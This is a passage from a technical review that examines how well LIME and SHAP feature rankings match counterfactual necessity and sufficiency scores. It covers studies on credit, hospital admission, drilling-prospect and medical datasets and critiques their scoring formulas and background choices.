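They ran both DiCE and Wachter's method on the first three datasets, but focused on DiCE for the hospital data because Wachter's method may fail to find several different counterfactuals. Few other programs could both restrict the search to chosen features and return more than one counterfactual.

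Kernel SHAP is slow with many background rows, so they used a single row containing the median of every feature, which they acknowledge could limit SHAP's performance. With one background row, any feature that already has the median value gets a SHAP value of exactly zero, because replacing it changes nothing. A borrower with the median income would therefore get zero for income, even if a lower income would reverse the prediction.

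### How often a top feature could reverse the prediction

On German-Credit, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and the scores were often below 30%. The other 17 features together reached almost 100%. Adult-Income showed a similar but weaker pattern.

The LendingClub data differed because one feature, the loan grade, dominates it. LendingClub assigns each loan one of seven grades based on the borrower's credit score and other information, so the grade is a forecast of repayment. LIME ranked it first for almost every borrower and SHAP for 73%. With DiCE set to find one counterfactual, changing LIME's top feature succeeded almost every time, but the success rate fell quickly as the number requested rose. Above four counterfactuals, changing the features outside the top three succeeded more often than changing the grade.

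The grade has few alternative values, so this fall doesn't show that the grade is unimportant. Suppose a borrower has grade B, and the classifier would predict non-payment for any grade from D to G. Only four counterfactuals exist, so the necessity score is 100% when one or four are requested, 67% when six are requested and 50% when eight are requested. A search that can change several features at once has many more combinations to use and is much less likely to run out.

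Necessity generally fell from the first-ranked feature to the third on these three datasets. The only exception was LIME's second feature on Adult-Income, which for most people was education. The paper doesn't explain this exception. LIME may have ranked education wrongly, but the number of levels in each categorical feature also affects the scores.

The paper's supplement repeats the test with sets of features, letting the search change the top two or top three together. Necessity rose, but when the search had to find more than one counterfactual per point, changing the top three features could not produce all of them. The shortfall was largest on German-Credit. Testing sets is closer to how people use explanations, since they usually read the top few features together, but on German-Credit it still compares three features with the other 17.

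### How often a top feature could preserve the prediction

On Adult-Income and German-Credit, the searches could hold a top feature fixed and still find almost all the counterfactuals they needed, even when they needed eight, so the sufficiency scores were close to zero. On LendingClub, fixing the second or third feature made no difference. Fixing the top feature made DiCE miss some counterfactuals when it needed more than one, but the sufficiency score stayed below 20%. Fixing the top three features together gave similarly low scores.

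Wachter's method gave higher sufficiency scores than DiCE on LendingClub because, for many borrowers, its random restarts did not find several distinct counterfactuals with the top feature fixed. The formula counts each failure as evidence of sufficiency. DiCE found most of these counterfactuals for the same classifier, so the difference in scores has little to do with the features.

The low scores are weak evidence against LIME and SHAP, because this formula pushes sufficiency towards zero whenever the search can change many other features. On German-Credit, the search could change 19 other features.

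### Importance scores built from counterfactuals

Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues also scored features by how often the searches changed them. On LendingClub, these scores agreed well with LIME and SHAP, because every method gave the loan grade high importance. They agreed less on Adult-Income. LIME ranked weekly working hours sixth on average, but Wachter's method changed that feature almost as often as LIME's top three. DiCE changed it nearly twice as often as sex, which LIME ranked fourth.

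The disagreement was greatest on German-Credit. For 98% of borrowers, DiCE's two most important features were the number of existing credits at the bank and the number of dependents. LIME ranked these 13th and 18th. LIME ranked the top feature from Wachter's method 16th. DiCE's average scores correlated below 0.25 with those of LIME and SHAP, and the correlation sometimes became negative as the number of counterfactuals increased. Wachter's method also agreed less with DiCE than with LIME and SHAP.

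Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues attribute much of this to a difference in purpose, since searches focus on necessity while LIME and SHAP focus on sufficiency. But the search itself could cause some of it. DiCE's diversity term rewards any difference between counterfactuals, including differences in features that barely affect the classifier. The same two minor features are unlikely to really be the most important ones for 98% of borrowers. Lowering the diversity weight from 1.0 to 0.5 or 0.25 barely changed DiCE's scores (the correlations stayed above 0.96), but none of these settings removed the diversity term.

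Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, show why counting changes can mislead. In their example, six features all equal 1, and the classifier gives a positive decision if x₁ = 1 and either x₂ = 1 or both x₃ and x₄ equal 1. A counterfactual sets the first five features to 0. Counting changes gives all five the same importance, although the classifier ignores x₅. Shapley values for the decision, with the counterfactual as the background, distinguish the features:

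| Feature | Share of the changes | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/5 | 7/12 |
| x₂ | 1/5 | 3/12 |
| x₃ | 1/5 | 1/12 |
| x₄ | 1/5 | 1/12 |
| x₅ | 1/5 | 0 |
| x₆ | 0 | 0 |

Albini and colleagues proved that the two approaches give the same result under certain conditions. One condition is that each counterfactual makes as few changes as possible, which neither DiCE nor Wachter's method guarantees.

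In *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens (2023) use a similar remedy, dividing the change in the classifier's output among the features that a counterfactual alters. In their example, a rejected credit card applicant would be approved with a salary of $4,000 instead of $1,200 and an age of 28 instead of 20. Salary accounts for 53.3% of the change in output and age for 46.7%, whereas a count of changes would treat them equally. These scores would probably be a better comparison for LIME and SHAP than how often a search changes each feature.

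### The hospital admission study

The hospital data comes from *Predicting hospital admission at emergency department triage using machine learning* (Hong, Haimovich and Taylor, 2018) and covers adult visits to three emergency departments between 2014 and 2017. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues reproduced one of that paper's neural networks, which uses 13 triage features, 9 demographic features and 200 yes/no features for patients' complaints. They trained it on 252,000 records, and it reached a precision and recall of 0.81.

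Necessity again fell from SHAP's first-ranked feature to its third, but with LIME, changing the third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing the first or second. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues trace this to the Emergency Severity Index, which LIME ranked third for about 26% of patients. A triage nurse assigns this index from 1 (most urgent) to 5, based on the patient's condition and the resources they will probably need, as *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?* explains. DiCE placed the index in the top ten for more than 60% of patients. It was also one of the three most informative features in Hong and colleagues' smaller model.

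A feature that ranks third for only a quarter of patients can double the average for that rank if it is necessary enough. If all the other features in LIME's top three were equally necessary, the severity index would have to produce e times as many counterfactuals as each of them, where

0.26e + 0.74 = 2

This gives e = 4.8. LIME may therefore have ranked the index too low for these patients, but the scoring formula could also explain much of the gap. LIME gave the most importance to complaints. With eight counterfactuals requested, a yes/no complaint can score at most 12.5%, while the index can reach 50%. Requesting only one counterfactual would remove the index's advantage, so a gap that remained would be better evidence against LIME.

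None of the top three features was sufficient. Holding any one of them fixed did not change DiCE's success rate, whether it had to find one counterfactual per patient or eight.

LIME's and SHAP's importance scores had almost no correlation on this dataset, although they had agreed well on the smaller ones. SHAP gave most complaints a score near zero, while LIME's scores varied. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that the two methods can differ greatly on complex models with many features. SHAP's use of median feature values as its background is another likely cause. If fewer than half of patients have a complaint, its median is 0, so SHAP gives it exactly zero for every patient without it. Most patients have only a few of the 200 complaints, which would explain SHAP's many near-zero scores.

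The disagreement affects what an auditor would conclude about fairness. LIME gave the most importance to complaints, SHAP to demographic features and DiCE to triage features. An auditor who used only LIME might decide that race, gender and religion had little influence on the predictions, while one who used SHAP would have reason to investigate their influence.

### Are the top features really "neither necessary nor sufficient"?

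Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues titled their poster for the paper "Top Features of LIME/SHAP are Neither Necessary Nor Sufficient", but in its text they claim only that highly ranked features "may often" be neither. The weaker claim fits the results better, because changing the loan grade was enough to reverse almost every LendingClub prediction, which makes the grade highly necessary by the usual meaning of the word.

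The benchmark also makes the top features look worse than they are. Suppose the top feature in German-Credit can reverse 30% of predictions, and each of the 17 features outside the top three can reverse 15%, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of the 17 can reverse a given prediction is

1 − 0.85¹⁷ = 94%

The benchmark scores three times as high as the top feature, even though the top feature is twice as necessary as any of the 17. With the five remaining features of Adult-Income, the same calculation gives the benchmark a score of 56%. The number of features alone could therefore explain why the contrast was sharper on German-Credit. A fairer benchmark would change one lower-ranked feature at a time, or compare the top three features with three others.

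The rankings did fairly well on the test Chowdhury and colleagues later proposed, which is whether necessity falls with rank. Of the eight rankings (two explainers on four datasets), the paper reports exceptions in only two, both from LIME. Random rankings would rarely do this well, although LIME and SHAP rankings of the same data are not independent. The test covered only the top three ranks, so it does not assess the order of the other 17 features in German-Credit or the other 219 in the hospital data.

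### Evidence from other studies

Later researchers have mostly changed the test instead of repeating it. Chowdhury and colleagues used forward counterfactuals on drilling data, Pawar and colleagues varied the neighbourhood, and several other studies address the same questions with different methods.

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) identifies a reason why an important feature might not be necessary. LIME and SHAP usually explain a classifier's score, but a necessity test counts changed decisions. In one example, three features all equal 1, and the decision is positive if

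A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ ≥ 1

The score is 22. With a background of zeros, SHAP assigns 6 to A₁, 6 to A₂ and 10 to A₃. Yet no change to A₃ can affect the decision. Even setting it to 0 leaves a score of 2, which still passes. Neither A₁ nor A₂ is necessary alone, but changing both reverses the decision. SHAP's values are correct for the score, so a low necessity score here would reflect the difference between explaining the score and explaining the decision.

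The paper also tests SHAP on the decisions of a simulated lender, using 71,938 LendingClub loans. It applies SHAP directly to the decision, which avoids the gap between scores and decisions. The requested amount was SHAP's top feature for all four rejected loans the paper examines. For Loans 1 and 4, reducing the amount to the average was enough to get the loan approved, so the top feature was necessary in the but-for sense.

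SHAP ranked the same features highest for these two loans, but raising the applicant's income to the average would reverse the decision only for Loan 4. A stricter lender would reject Loan 4 unless both the amount and the income improved, so changing just one of them would no longer reverse the decision. When the paper limits SHAP to these two features, each scores 0.5 under both lending policies, so the ranking can stay the same even when each feature's necessity falls from 1 to 0.

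The explanations also depended on the replacement value. When each feature was replaced with the value expected for similar approved applicants, instead of the overall average, the loan amount no longer explained any of the four rejections, and low income became the main reason. Loan 1, for example, was $16,122 larger than the average loan but only $123 larger than expected for a similar applicant.

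SHAP's background also affects how useful its top features are for reversing a decision. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) replaced the usual background with the 100 nearest training rows that had received the other decision. It tested this on home-equity credit, LendingClub and wine-quality data, measuring how far the top features had to change to reverse the outcome. On all three datasets, the new background beat the standard ones more often than it lost to them. Some of the advantage may come from the new version setting a direction of change for each individual, while the standard versions used one direction for everyone. Even so, the result suggests that a test with a single median row as the background should not be used to judge SHAP in general.

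Bharti and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about sufficiency, using image classifiers and a less strict definition. They call a set of features sufficient if the average prediction stays close to the original when the other features vary. In tests on 20 brain scans and 100 photographs of faces, many popular explanation methods, including a version of SHAP, found sufficient sets of pixels, but none reliably found necessary ones. This does not overturn the results on credit data, because a set of pixels is very different from one column of a table. But it shows that results on sufficiency can depend on whether a feature must preserve the prediction on average or against every change that a search can find.

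## Results on oil and gas drilling prospects with forward counterfactuals

Chowdhury and colleagues applied the rank-average test to four classifiers that predict whether a well will find oil or gas. SHAP's rankings matched the sufficiency scores for all four. For two of the four, though, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked second had higher average necessity scores than those they ranked first. The published counts of how often each feature held each rank suggest that one pair of features caused most of this reversal.

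### The drilling data

A prospect is a place where geologists think there may be oil or gas. Before drilling, they look for direct hydrocarbon indicators (DHIs), which are patterns in seismic reflections that oil or gas can produce. One example is a flat spot, a roughly level reflection where oil or gas meets the water below it.

The data come from a consortium that oil companies set up in 2001 to compare these indicators with drilling results. *Relating Seismic Interpretation to Reserve / Resource Calculations* (Roden, Forrest and Holeywell, 2012) describes the database when it held 217 prospects from 41 companies, with about as many successes as dry holes. The database includes a "DHI index", which estimates how likely a seismic anomaly is to come from hydrocarbons. Almost every well with an index above 20% succeeded.

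The indicators can also be misleading, because a small amount of leftover gas can produce the same seismic signal as a full reservoir. A well counts as a success if it finds hydrocarbons that can flow. Roden and colleagues attribute 23% of the dry holes to leftover gas and 49% to sands that contained only water, so a classifier trained on this data will probably make some mistakes however well it uses the indicators.

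Chowdhury and colleagues single out seven "high-level" features: the class of seismic anomaly, an initial geology-based probability of success, the DHI index, a calibrated probability of success, and three data-quality scores. Because the data is confidential, they number the features 1 to 7 in their results instead of naming them. If the numbers follow that order, feature 3 is the DHI index and feature 4 is the calibrated probability. This would fit the earlier study by Mustafa and AlRegib, in which LIME gave the most weight to the index and the final probability.

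The size of the dataset is unclear. The paper reports 35 features, while Chowdhury and colleagues reported 33 features and 350 prospects in their 2023 slides. The paper's results imply smaller numbers. Every training accuracy is a whole number divided by 234 (for example, 186/234 = 0.7949), which suggests 234 training prospects and, with the 101 test prospects, 335 in total. The rank counts add up only if there were 23 features besides the top seven, or 30 in total. Perhaps the researchers dropped a few features and prospects before training.

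### Four classifiers with similar accuracy

Chowdhury and colleagues used 70% of the prospects for training and 30% for testing. They trained each type of classifier twice, once on all the features and once on only the top seven.

| Classifier | All features: training | All features: test | Top seven: training | Top seven: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
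| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Voting classifier | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Each classifier predicted between 72 and 76 of the 101 test cases correctly. The standard error of each accuracy is about 4 percentage points, so the test set can't show which classifier is best.

The extra features made little difference to accuracy. Mustafa and AlRegib reached test accuracies of 0.75 to 0.81 with six features and 258 prospects. However, they included only one kind of geological setting, and only one of their three models, a logistic regression, was of a type that Chowdhury and colleagues used.

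The random forest classified every training prospect correctly but only three-quarters of the test prospects, so it had memorised much of its training data. It still wasn't noticeably worse than the other classifiers on new prospects, but some of the decision changes that the necessity score counts could reflect quirks of individual training prospects.

The voting classifier combines the other three models, with weights of 1 for logistic regression, 5 for naive Bayes and 1 for the random forest. If it averages their probabilities, the predicted probability of success is

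P = (P_LR + 5 P_NB + P_RF) / 7

The average stays above 0.5 when naive Bayes gives a probability above 0.7, and below 0.5 when it gives one below 0.3, whatever the other two models predict. Naive Bayes therefore determines most of the voting classifier's decisions unless its probabilities often fall between 0.3 and 0.7. The two classifiers' results are nearly duplicates, and their counts of correct training predictions differ by only one in each setting.

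### What the robustness test found

The table gives the results as Chowdhury and colleagues describe them. They use "robust" to mean that the average score falls as the rank goes down.

| Classifier | LIME, necessity | SHAP, necessity | SHAP, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | No reversal reported | Robust | Robust |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | Rank 2 above rank 1 | Rank 2 above rank 1 | Robust |
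| Random forest | Robust (LIME's best result) | Robust | Robust |
| Voting classifier | Rank 2 above rank 1 | Rank 2 above rank 1 | Robust |

LIME and SHAP both fail on necessity for the same two models, naive Bayes and the voting classifier, so the necessity result depends more on the classifier than on the explainer. Because naive Bayes dominates the voting classifier, this is mostly evidence about naive Bayes.

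Chowdhury and colleagues concluded in 2023 that importance scores from both LIME and SHAP correspond to how sufficient a feature is. The later paper makes this claim only for SHAP. The 2023 conclusion fits the view of Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues that both methods are by construction closer to sufficiency than to necessity. However, the experiments by Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues gave sufficiency scores near zero and necessity scores that mostly fell with rank, roughly the opposite of the drilling results. The two groups' sufficiency results don't really conflict, because the groups use very different formulas for sufficiency.

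### Why second-ranked features looked more necessary

Chowdhury and colleagues count how often each feature came first, in the top two, in the top three and in the top five. Subtracting neighbouring columns gives the number of times a feature held each rank. The table below shows these differences for naive Bayes with all features.

| Feature | SHAP, first | SHAP, second | LIME, first | LIME, second |
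|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Feature 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Feature 3 | 3 | 50 | 6 | 38 |
| Feature 4 | 71 | 15 | 48 | 13 |
| Features 5 to 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The other 23 | 14 | 22 | 33 | 36 |

SHAP put feature 4 first for 71 of the 101 prospects and feature 3 second for 50. The test looks up each feature's global score, so the rank-1 average is mostly feature 4's score and the rank-2 average is heavily influenced by feature 3's. If Γ₃ and Γ₄ are their global necessity scores, the difference between the SHAP averages for the two ranks is

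A(2) − A(1) = (47Γ₃ − 56Γ₄ + smaller terms) / 101

The smaller terms cover the remaining features, whose counts changed much less between the two ranks. If those features had scores of zero, rank 2 would score higher than rank 1 whenever feature 3 was at least 1.2 times as necessary as feature 4. If those features were as necessary as feature 4, feature 3 would only have to be more necessary than feature 4. The condition is similar for LIME, where the main terms are 32Γ₃ − 35Γ₄. The voting classifier shows the same pattern, with SHAP ranking feature 4 first 76 times and feature 3 second 60 times.

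So the reversal almost certainly means feature 3 has a higher global necessity score than feature 4 under naive Bayes. It doesn't mean LIME and SHAP misranked these features for most prospects, since even a perfect explainer can fail when its individual rankings are compared with global scores.

Naive Bayes is simple enough to show how a lower-ranked feature could be more necessary. The model treats the features as independent within each class, so the log-odds of success are a sum with one term per feature:

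log-odds = constant + Σⱼ [log p(xⱼ | success) − log p(xⱼ | failure)]

When SHAP explains the log-odds, a feature's SHAP value is its term minus that term's average, so it measures how unusual the feature's present contribution is. Necessity instead depends on how far the term can move when the researcher tries other values of the feature.

Suppose a prospect has log-odds of +2, with +1.5 from feature 4 and +1 from feature 3, and both terms average zero in the data. SHAP then ranks feature 4 first. Suppose also that the counterfactual values spread feature 4's term evenly between −1.5 and +1.5, and feature 3's between −4 and +1. Changing feature 4 reverses the prediction a third of the time, when its term falls below −0.5. Changing feature 3 reverses it 60% of the time, when its term falls below −1. Feature 3 is therefore more necessary, even though SHAP ranks the contributions correctly.

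Chowdhury and colleagues don't state the range of values they tried, so the choice of range could explain some of the reversal. Dependence between the features probably doesn't explain it. If feature 3 is the DHI index and feature 4 is partly calculated from it, a proper change to the index would also change feature 4. Naive Bayes would then lose support from both terms, and feature 3 would look even more necessary.

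### How LIME and SHAP both passed on the random forest

On the random forest, the two explainers usually put different features first, but Chowdhury and colleagues found both robust for necessity.

| Random forest, all features | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, first | 24 | 48 | 25 | 4 |
| LIME, second | 10 | 22 | 51 | 18 |
| SHAP, first | 19 | 20 | 55 | 7 |
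| SHAP, second | 15 | 43 | 19 | 24 |

LIME usually ranked feature 3 first, while SHAP usually ranked feature 4 first. The counts of first-place rankings imply that the two methods put different features first for at least 34 of the 101 prospects.

Both can pass because the test only needs the averages to fall. Suppose for simplicity that only features 3 and 4 have necessity scores above zero. LIME's rank-1 average is higher than its rank-2 average if

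48Γ₃ + 25Γ₄ > 22Γ₃ + 51Γ₄

which simplifies to Γ₃ > Γ₄. For SHAP, the condition is

20Γ₃ + 55Γ₄ > 43Γ₃ + 19Γ₄

or Γ₃ < 1.57Γ₄. Both methods therefore pass if feature 3 is anywhere between 1 and 1.57 times as necessary as feature 4. A geologist who wanted to know which of the two mattered more for a particular prospect would get conflicting answers from two explainers that had passed the same test.

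LIME's rankings also changed sharply with the number of features. When the random forest used only the top seven features, LIME ranked feature 4 first for 100 of the 101 prospects, up from 25. SHAP's count rose only from 55 to 71. The seven-feature forest is a different model, so some change is reasonable, but LIME's tendency to rank feature 3 first evidently depended on which other features were included.

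### One feature can be enough for a pass

Logistic regression gives an even weaker test of the ranking. With all features, SHAP put feature 4 first for 56 prospects, second for 11 and third for 5. The 23 features outside the top seven filled nearly all the remaining places in the top three.

Suppose those other features all have the same global score, g, and feature 4's score is higher by d. SHAP's averages for the first three ranks are then g + 0.55d, g + 0.11d and g + 0.05d. These fall as the test requires, however SHAP orders the other features. SHAP could therefore pass simply because it tends to rank feature 4 highly. This also applies to sufficiency, because the test uses the same rankings for both scores.

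LIME put feature 4 first for 49 prospects, second for none and third for one. On the same assumption, its average for rank 3 would be very slightly higher than its average for rank 2. This may be why Chowdhury and colleagues call SHAP's result on logistic regression robust, but not LIME's.

The counts also show that this classifier made little use of some of the experts' summary measures. LIME never placed any of the other six high-level features in its top three when all features were available, but it ranked feature 1 second for 95 prospects when only the seven high-level features were used. Logistic regression may have found the same information in the more detailed columns, which would make the summaries redundant. A global score near zero for such a feature would describe how this classifier used it, not how useful the feature is to a geologist.

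### What SHAP's sufficiency result adds

Under naive Bayes, the same SHAP rankings fail the necessity test but pass the sufficiency test, so the features' relative global scores must differ between the two measures. If features 3 and 4 dominate both comparisons, feature 3 is more than about 1.2 times as necessary as feature 4 but less than 1.2 times as sufficient. Feature 4 could well be more sufficient than feature 3.

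This is plausible if feature 4 is the calibrated probability. That probability combines geology, seismic indicators and data quality, so copying a high value from a successful prospect would give a classifier strong evidence of success in one step. But the copied value could contradict other columns, for example if the DHI index is low.

SHAP passed with all four classifiers, which is better evidence that it finds the most sufficient feature in this dataset than that it orders the rest correctly. All four classifiers were trained on the same prospects, one is mostly a copy of another, and feature 4 came first most often in every case. Chowdhury and colleagues go further and take the result as proof that SHAP's rankings correspond to sufficiency.

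### How far the results can be trusted

The rank counts are fairly reliable. For naive Bayes, SHAP ranked feature 4 first in 70% of test cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 61% to 79%, so it would probably also rank feature 4 first most often in a different sample of prospects. The scores are less certain. Chowdhury and colleagues plot them without error bars, and small gaps between ranks could disappear with another split of the data. Repeating the 70:30 split many times and retraining the classifiers each time would show how often each reversal occurs.

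Low accuracy is a limited problem for this test because LIME and SHAP explain what a classifier does, and an explanation can correctly describe a classifier that is wrong about the well. But a quarter of the test predictions were wrong, so high scores are weak evidence about the geology. Mustafa and AlRegib found a case in which a classifier wrongly predicted failure while treating a low initial probability of success as evidence for success. They suggest that this kind of explanation should prompt an expert to look for unusual data or a bug. A test based only on ranks would miss it because ranks omit the sign of the attribution, which makes the explanation suspicious.

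Chowdhury and colleagues say their test reveals which explainer works best with which classifier on this dataset, but the evidence supports only a narrower recommendation. On naive Bayes, users should not assume that either explainer's top feature is the one whose change would most often reverse a prediction. The results give no good reason to prefer LIME or SHAP on the random forest, and the necessity results for logistic regression favour SHAP only slightly.

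No outside group is known to have replicated these results, and the drilling data is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily repeat the analysis. They could still run the same procedure on public tables, because *Explaining Explainers*, a 2023 workshop paper by Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, proposed the scores for sparse tables with many features in general. Their slides from that year list analyses of LIME and SHAP on breast cancer, Adult-Income and German-Credit data, but the later paper's experiments use only the drilling prospects. Full results on the income and credit data would be especially useful because Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues tested the same two datasets with searched counterfactuals. Running both methods on one classifier would show how much of the disagreement between the studies comes from the scores and how much from the data.

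## How the choice of neighbourhood changes the result

LIME and SHAP both compute an explanation from a neighbourhood of real or altered points, which LIME draws at random and SHAP takes from background rows. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues tested each explainer with only its usual neighbourhood, so that choice could have caused the top features' poor scores. Pawar and colleagues tested this by varying the neighbourhood. SHAP's rankings agreed much better with the necessity and sufficiency scores when its points came from the opposite class, but LIME's agreement barely changed.

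### Three medical datasets and a range of samples

| Dataset | Records | Features | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancer | 1,256 | 24 | 97.1% |
| Heart disease | 297 | 13 | 85.2% |
| Diabetes | 768 | 7 | 75.6% |

On each dataset, Pawar and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted feature values and compares the total with a threshold. To build a neighbourhood, they replaced feature values with others from the training data and kept the altered rows nearest to the input. They measured distance with the Mahalanobis metric, which accounts for each feature's spread and for correlations between features.

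They then varied the share of samples from the opposite class: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. In another variant, they altered one feature at a time, then pairs, then larger sets, so that more samples stayed close to the input. This made little difference to SHAP or LIME.

They ran LIME only on samples containing both classes, arguing that it needs both to fit its linear model. LIME normally fits predicted probabilities, which also vary within a class, so this restriction may be unnecessary.

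The scores follow *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022), which adopted Galhotra and colleagues' definitions. Those definitions are Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, calculated among the input's neighbours. Necessity therefore starts from neighbours that share the input's class and its value of the feature, while sufficiency starts from neighbours with the other class and a different value.

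Finally, they compared each explainer's ranking with each score's, using Kendall's tau.

### SHAP improved with opposite-class samples

The table shows SHAP's average correlation with the necessity ranking.

| Samples from the opposite class | Heart disease | Cervical cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| 75% | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
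| All | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.20 means the two rankings put 60% of feature pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.61 means about 80%. Random rankings would agree on about half. The steady rise for heart disease and diabetes is hard to attribute to chance, but on cervical cancer the benefit stops at an even mix.

Averaged over all the neighbourhoods, SHAP's correlation with necessity was 0.45 for heart disease, 0.44 for cervical cancer and 0.65 for diabetes. LIME's correlations were 0.28, 0.16 and 0.56. These averages cover different neighbourhoods, because LIME did not use the single-class samples. The choice of explainer still mattered when both used balanced samples, with correlations of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.66 for SHAP and 0.29, 0.18 and 0.58 for LIME.

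On the heart disease data, LIME's correlation with necessity was 0.28 or 0.29 for every class mix. On the cervical cancer data, it varied more, from 0.12 to 0.18. Pawar and colleagues report that LIME's best neighbourhood gave a 33% higher correlation with sufficiency than standard LIME. Since the class mix made little difference, most of this gain probably came from using nearby rows instead of the samples LIME usually draws.

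The sufficiency results for SHAP were similar. Moving from same-class to opposite-class samples raised the correlation from 0.21 to 0.62 for heart disease and from 0.17 to 0.44 for cervical cancer. The diabetes figures are unusable because six of the eight entries in that row of the published table repeat the row above, probably through a copying error.

The best opposite-class neighbourhood improved the correlation by about 30% over standard SHAP. This comparison is a better measure of the practical benefit than the one with same-class samples, which few people would choose as a background.

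### Why the background matters so much to SHAP

Pawar and colleagues explain SHAP's lead by the large weights it gives to subsets that contain almost all or almost none of the input's values. When almost all the values come from the input, removing one feature tests whether the prediction changes without it, which is close to necessity. When almost all come from the background, adding one feature tests whether it is enough to change the prediction, which is close to sufficiency. LIME's weights depend only on distance from the input, and its coefficients are local slopes.

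However, Kernel SHAP's weights are less extreme when totalled by subset size. With 13 features, a one-feature subset gets 462 times the weight of a six-feature subset. But there are 1,716 six-feature subsets and only 13 one-feature subsets, so the one-feature subsets get only 3.5 times as much weight in total. In the Shapley formula, the two extreme cases (every other feature known, or none) together get 29% of the weight with 7 features, 15% with 13 and 8% with 24.

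The weights also can't explain much about a linear classifier. Lundberg and Lee show that if the output is a weighted sum and the features are independent, the SHAP value of feature j is

φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ])

where wⱼ is the feature's weight in the model and E[xⱼ] is its average in the background. Adding the feature has the same effect whichever other features are known, so any weighting of the subsets gives the same answer. Only the background averages matter. This is exact for the support vector machine's weighted total. If SHAP explained a probability derived from that total, the subset weights would have some influence.

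Suppose a classifier labels a patient ill when x₁ + 1.5x₂ ≥ 12, and a patient has x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6, for a score of 17. The SHAP values depend on the comparison group:

| Background | Average x₁ | Average x₂ | SHAP, x₁ | SHAP, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 8 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Half ill, half healthy | 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Healthy patients | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1.5 |

Giving this patient the healthy average for x₁ lowers the score to 11 and changes the label, but doing the same for x₂ lowers it only to 15.5. Sufficiency also ranks x₁ above x₂. An average healthy patient scores 9.5, which rises to 15.5 with this patient's x₁ but only to 11 with this patient's x₂. SHAP ranks x₁ first when this patient is compared with healthy patients but last when compared with ill ones, because a high x₁ is normal among ill patients.

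LIME's coefficients would be close to 1 and 1.5 with any of these samples, so it would always rank x₂ first. A linear function has the same slopes everywhere, which probably explains why the class mix barely affected LIME in Pawar and colleagues' tests.

Using same-class samples also worsens the problem with ranking attributions by absolute value. In a linear model, if the background is everyone in the patient's class, each feature's SHAP values average zero over that class. Many patients will therefore have large negative values, which rank highly even though those features have little necessity. This could explain some of the low correlation on heart disease.

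### How much of the gain comes from matching the measure

With an opposite-class background, SHAP correlates better with the sufficiency score partly because the two calculations overlap. The sufficiency score copies one of the input's values into an opposite-class row and checks whether the class changes. SHAP does almost the same thing whenever it adds a feature to a row of background values. The better correlation therefore doesn't show that the explanation has become more accurate in general.

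The cervical cancer results support this reading. Moving to opposite-class samples raised the correlation with sufficiency by 0.27 but with necessity by only 0.08. On heart disease, though, both correlations rose by 0.41. The necessity score starts from same-class neighbours, so shared starting points can't explain the rise in its correlation. A likelier reason is that necessity counts class changes, which values typical of the other class tend to cause.

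The scores may also have changed between neighbourhoods. Pawar and colleagues describe passing each input and its neighbourhood to both the explainers and the scoring step. If they calculated the scores from those same samples, they judged explanations from different neighbourhoods against different scores. It is also unclear how they scored sufficiency with same-class samples, which contain no opposite-class rows to start from. Their code is public, so another team could calculate the scores once, from a fixed set of samples, and vary only the explainer's neighbourhood.

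Using a linear classifier also limits what the study can establish about LIME. With a curved decision boundary, the slope varies from place to place, so the samples could matter much more. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) gives examples in which LIME, because of its samples, followed the overall shape of a non-linear classifier's boundary instead of the part nearest the input. Pawar and colleagues also assume that features are independent, which is doubtful for medical measurements such as age and blood pressure.

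In a smaller follow-up, *The Dynamics of Explainability*, Pawar, O'Reilly and colleagues used a different measure of sufficiency. They checked how often SHAP's top three features for heart disease were together enough to preserve the classification while the other features varied. This was true for 46% of patients with the standard background, 60% with balanced samples, 86% with opposite-class samples and 6% with same-class samples. The researchers don't report how many patients they tested or how often three random features would be enough. Even so, the gap between 6% and 86% is large enough to take into account when choosing a background.

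### Each background answers a different question

The best background depends on what the user wants to know. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* notes that a rejected applicant might ask how they differ from accepted applicants in general, or why similar applicants succeeded. SHAP addresses the first question when the background is all accepted applicants, and the second when it is only the nearest ones. A feature can count in an applicant's favour when the background is the whole training set but against them when it is only nearby accepted applicants.

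In the follow-up study, for example, the classifier labelled one of the heart disease patients healthy with a probability of 0.72. The patient's "major vessels" count was 1. Lowering the count to 0 raised the probability to 0.90, while raising it to 2 reversed the classification. The average count, rounded to the nearest whole number, was 0 among the same-class samples and 2 among the opposite-class samples. In a linear model, this feature's SHAP value would therefore have opposite signs with the two backgrounds. Only the opposite-class background has a typical count that would reverse the classification.

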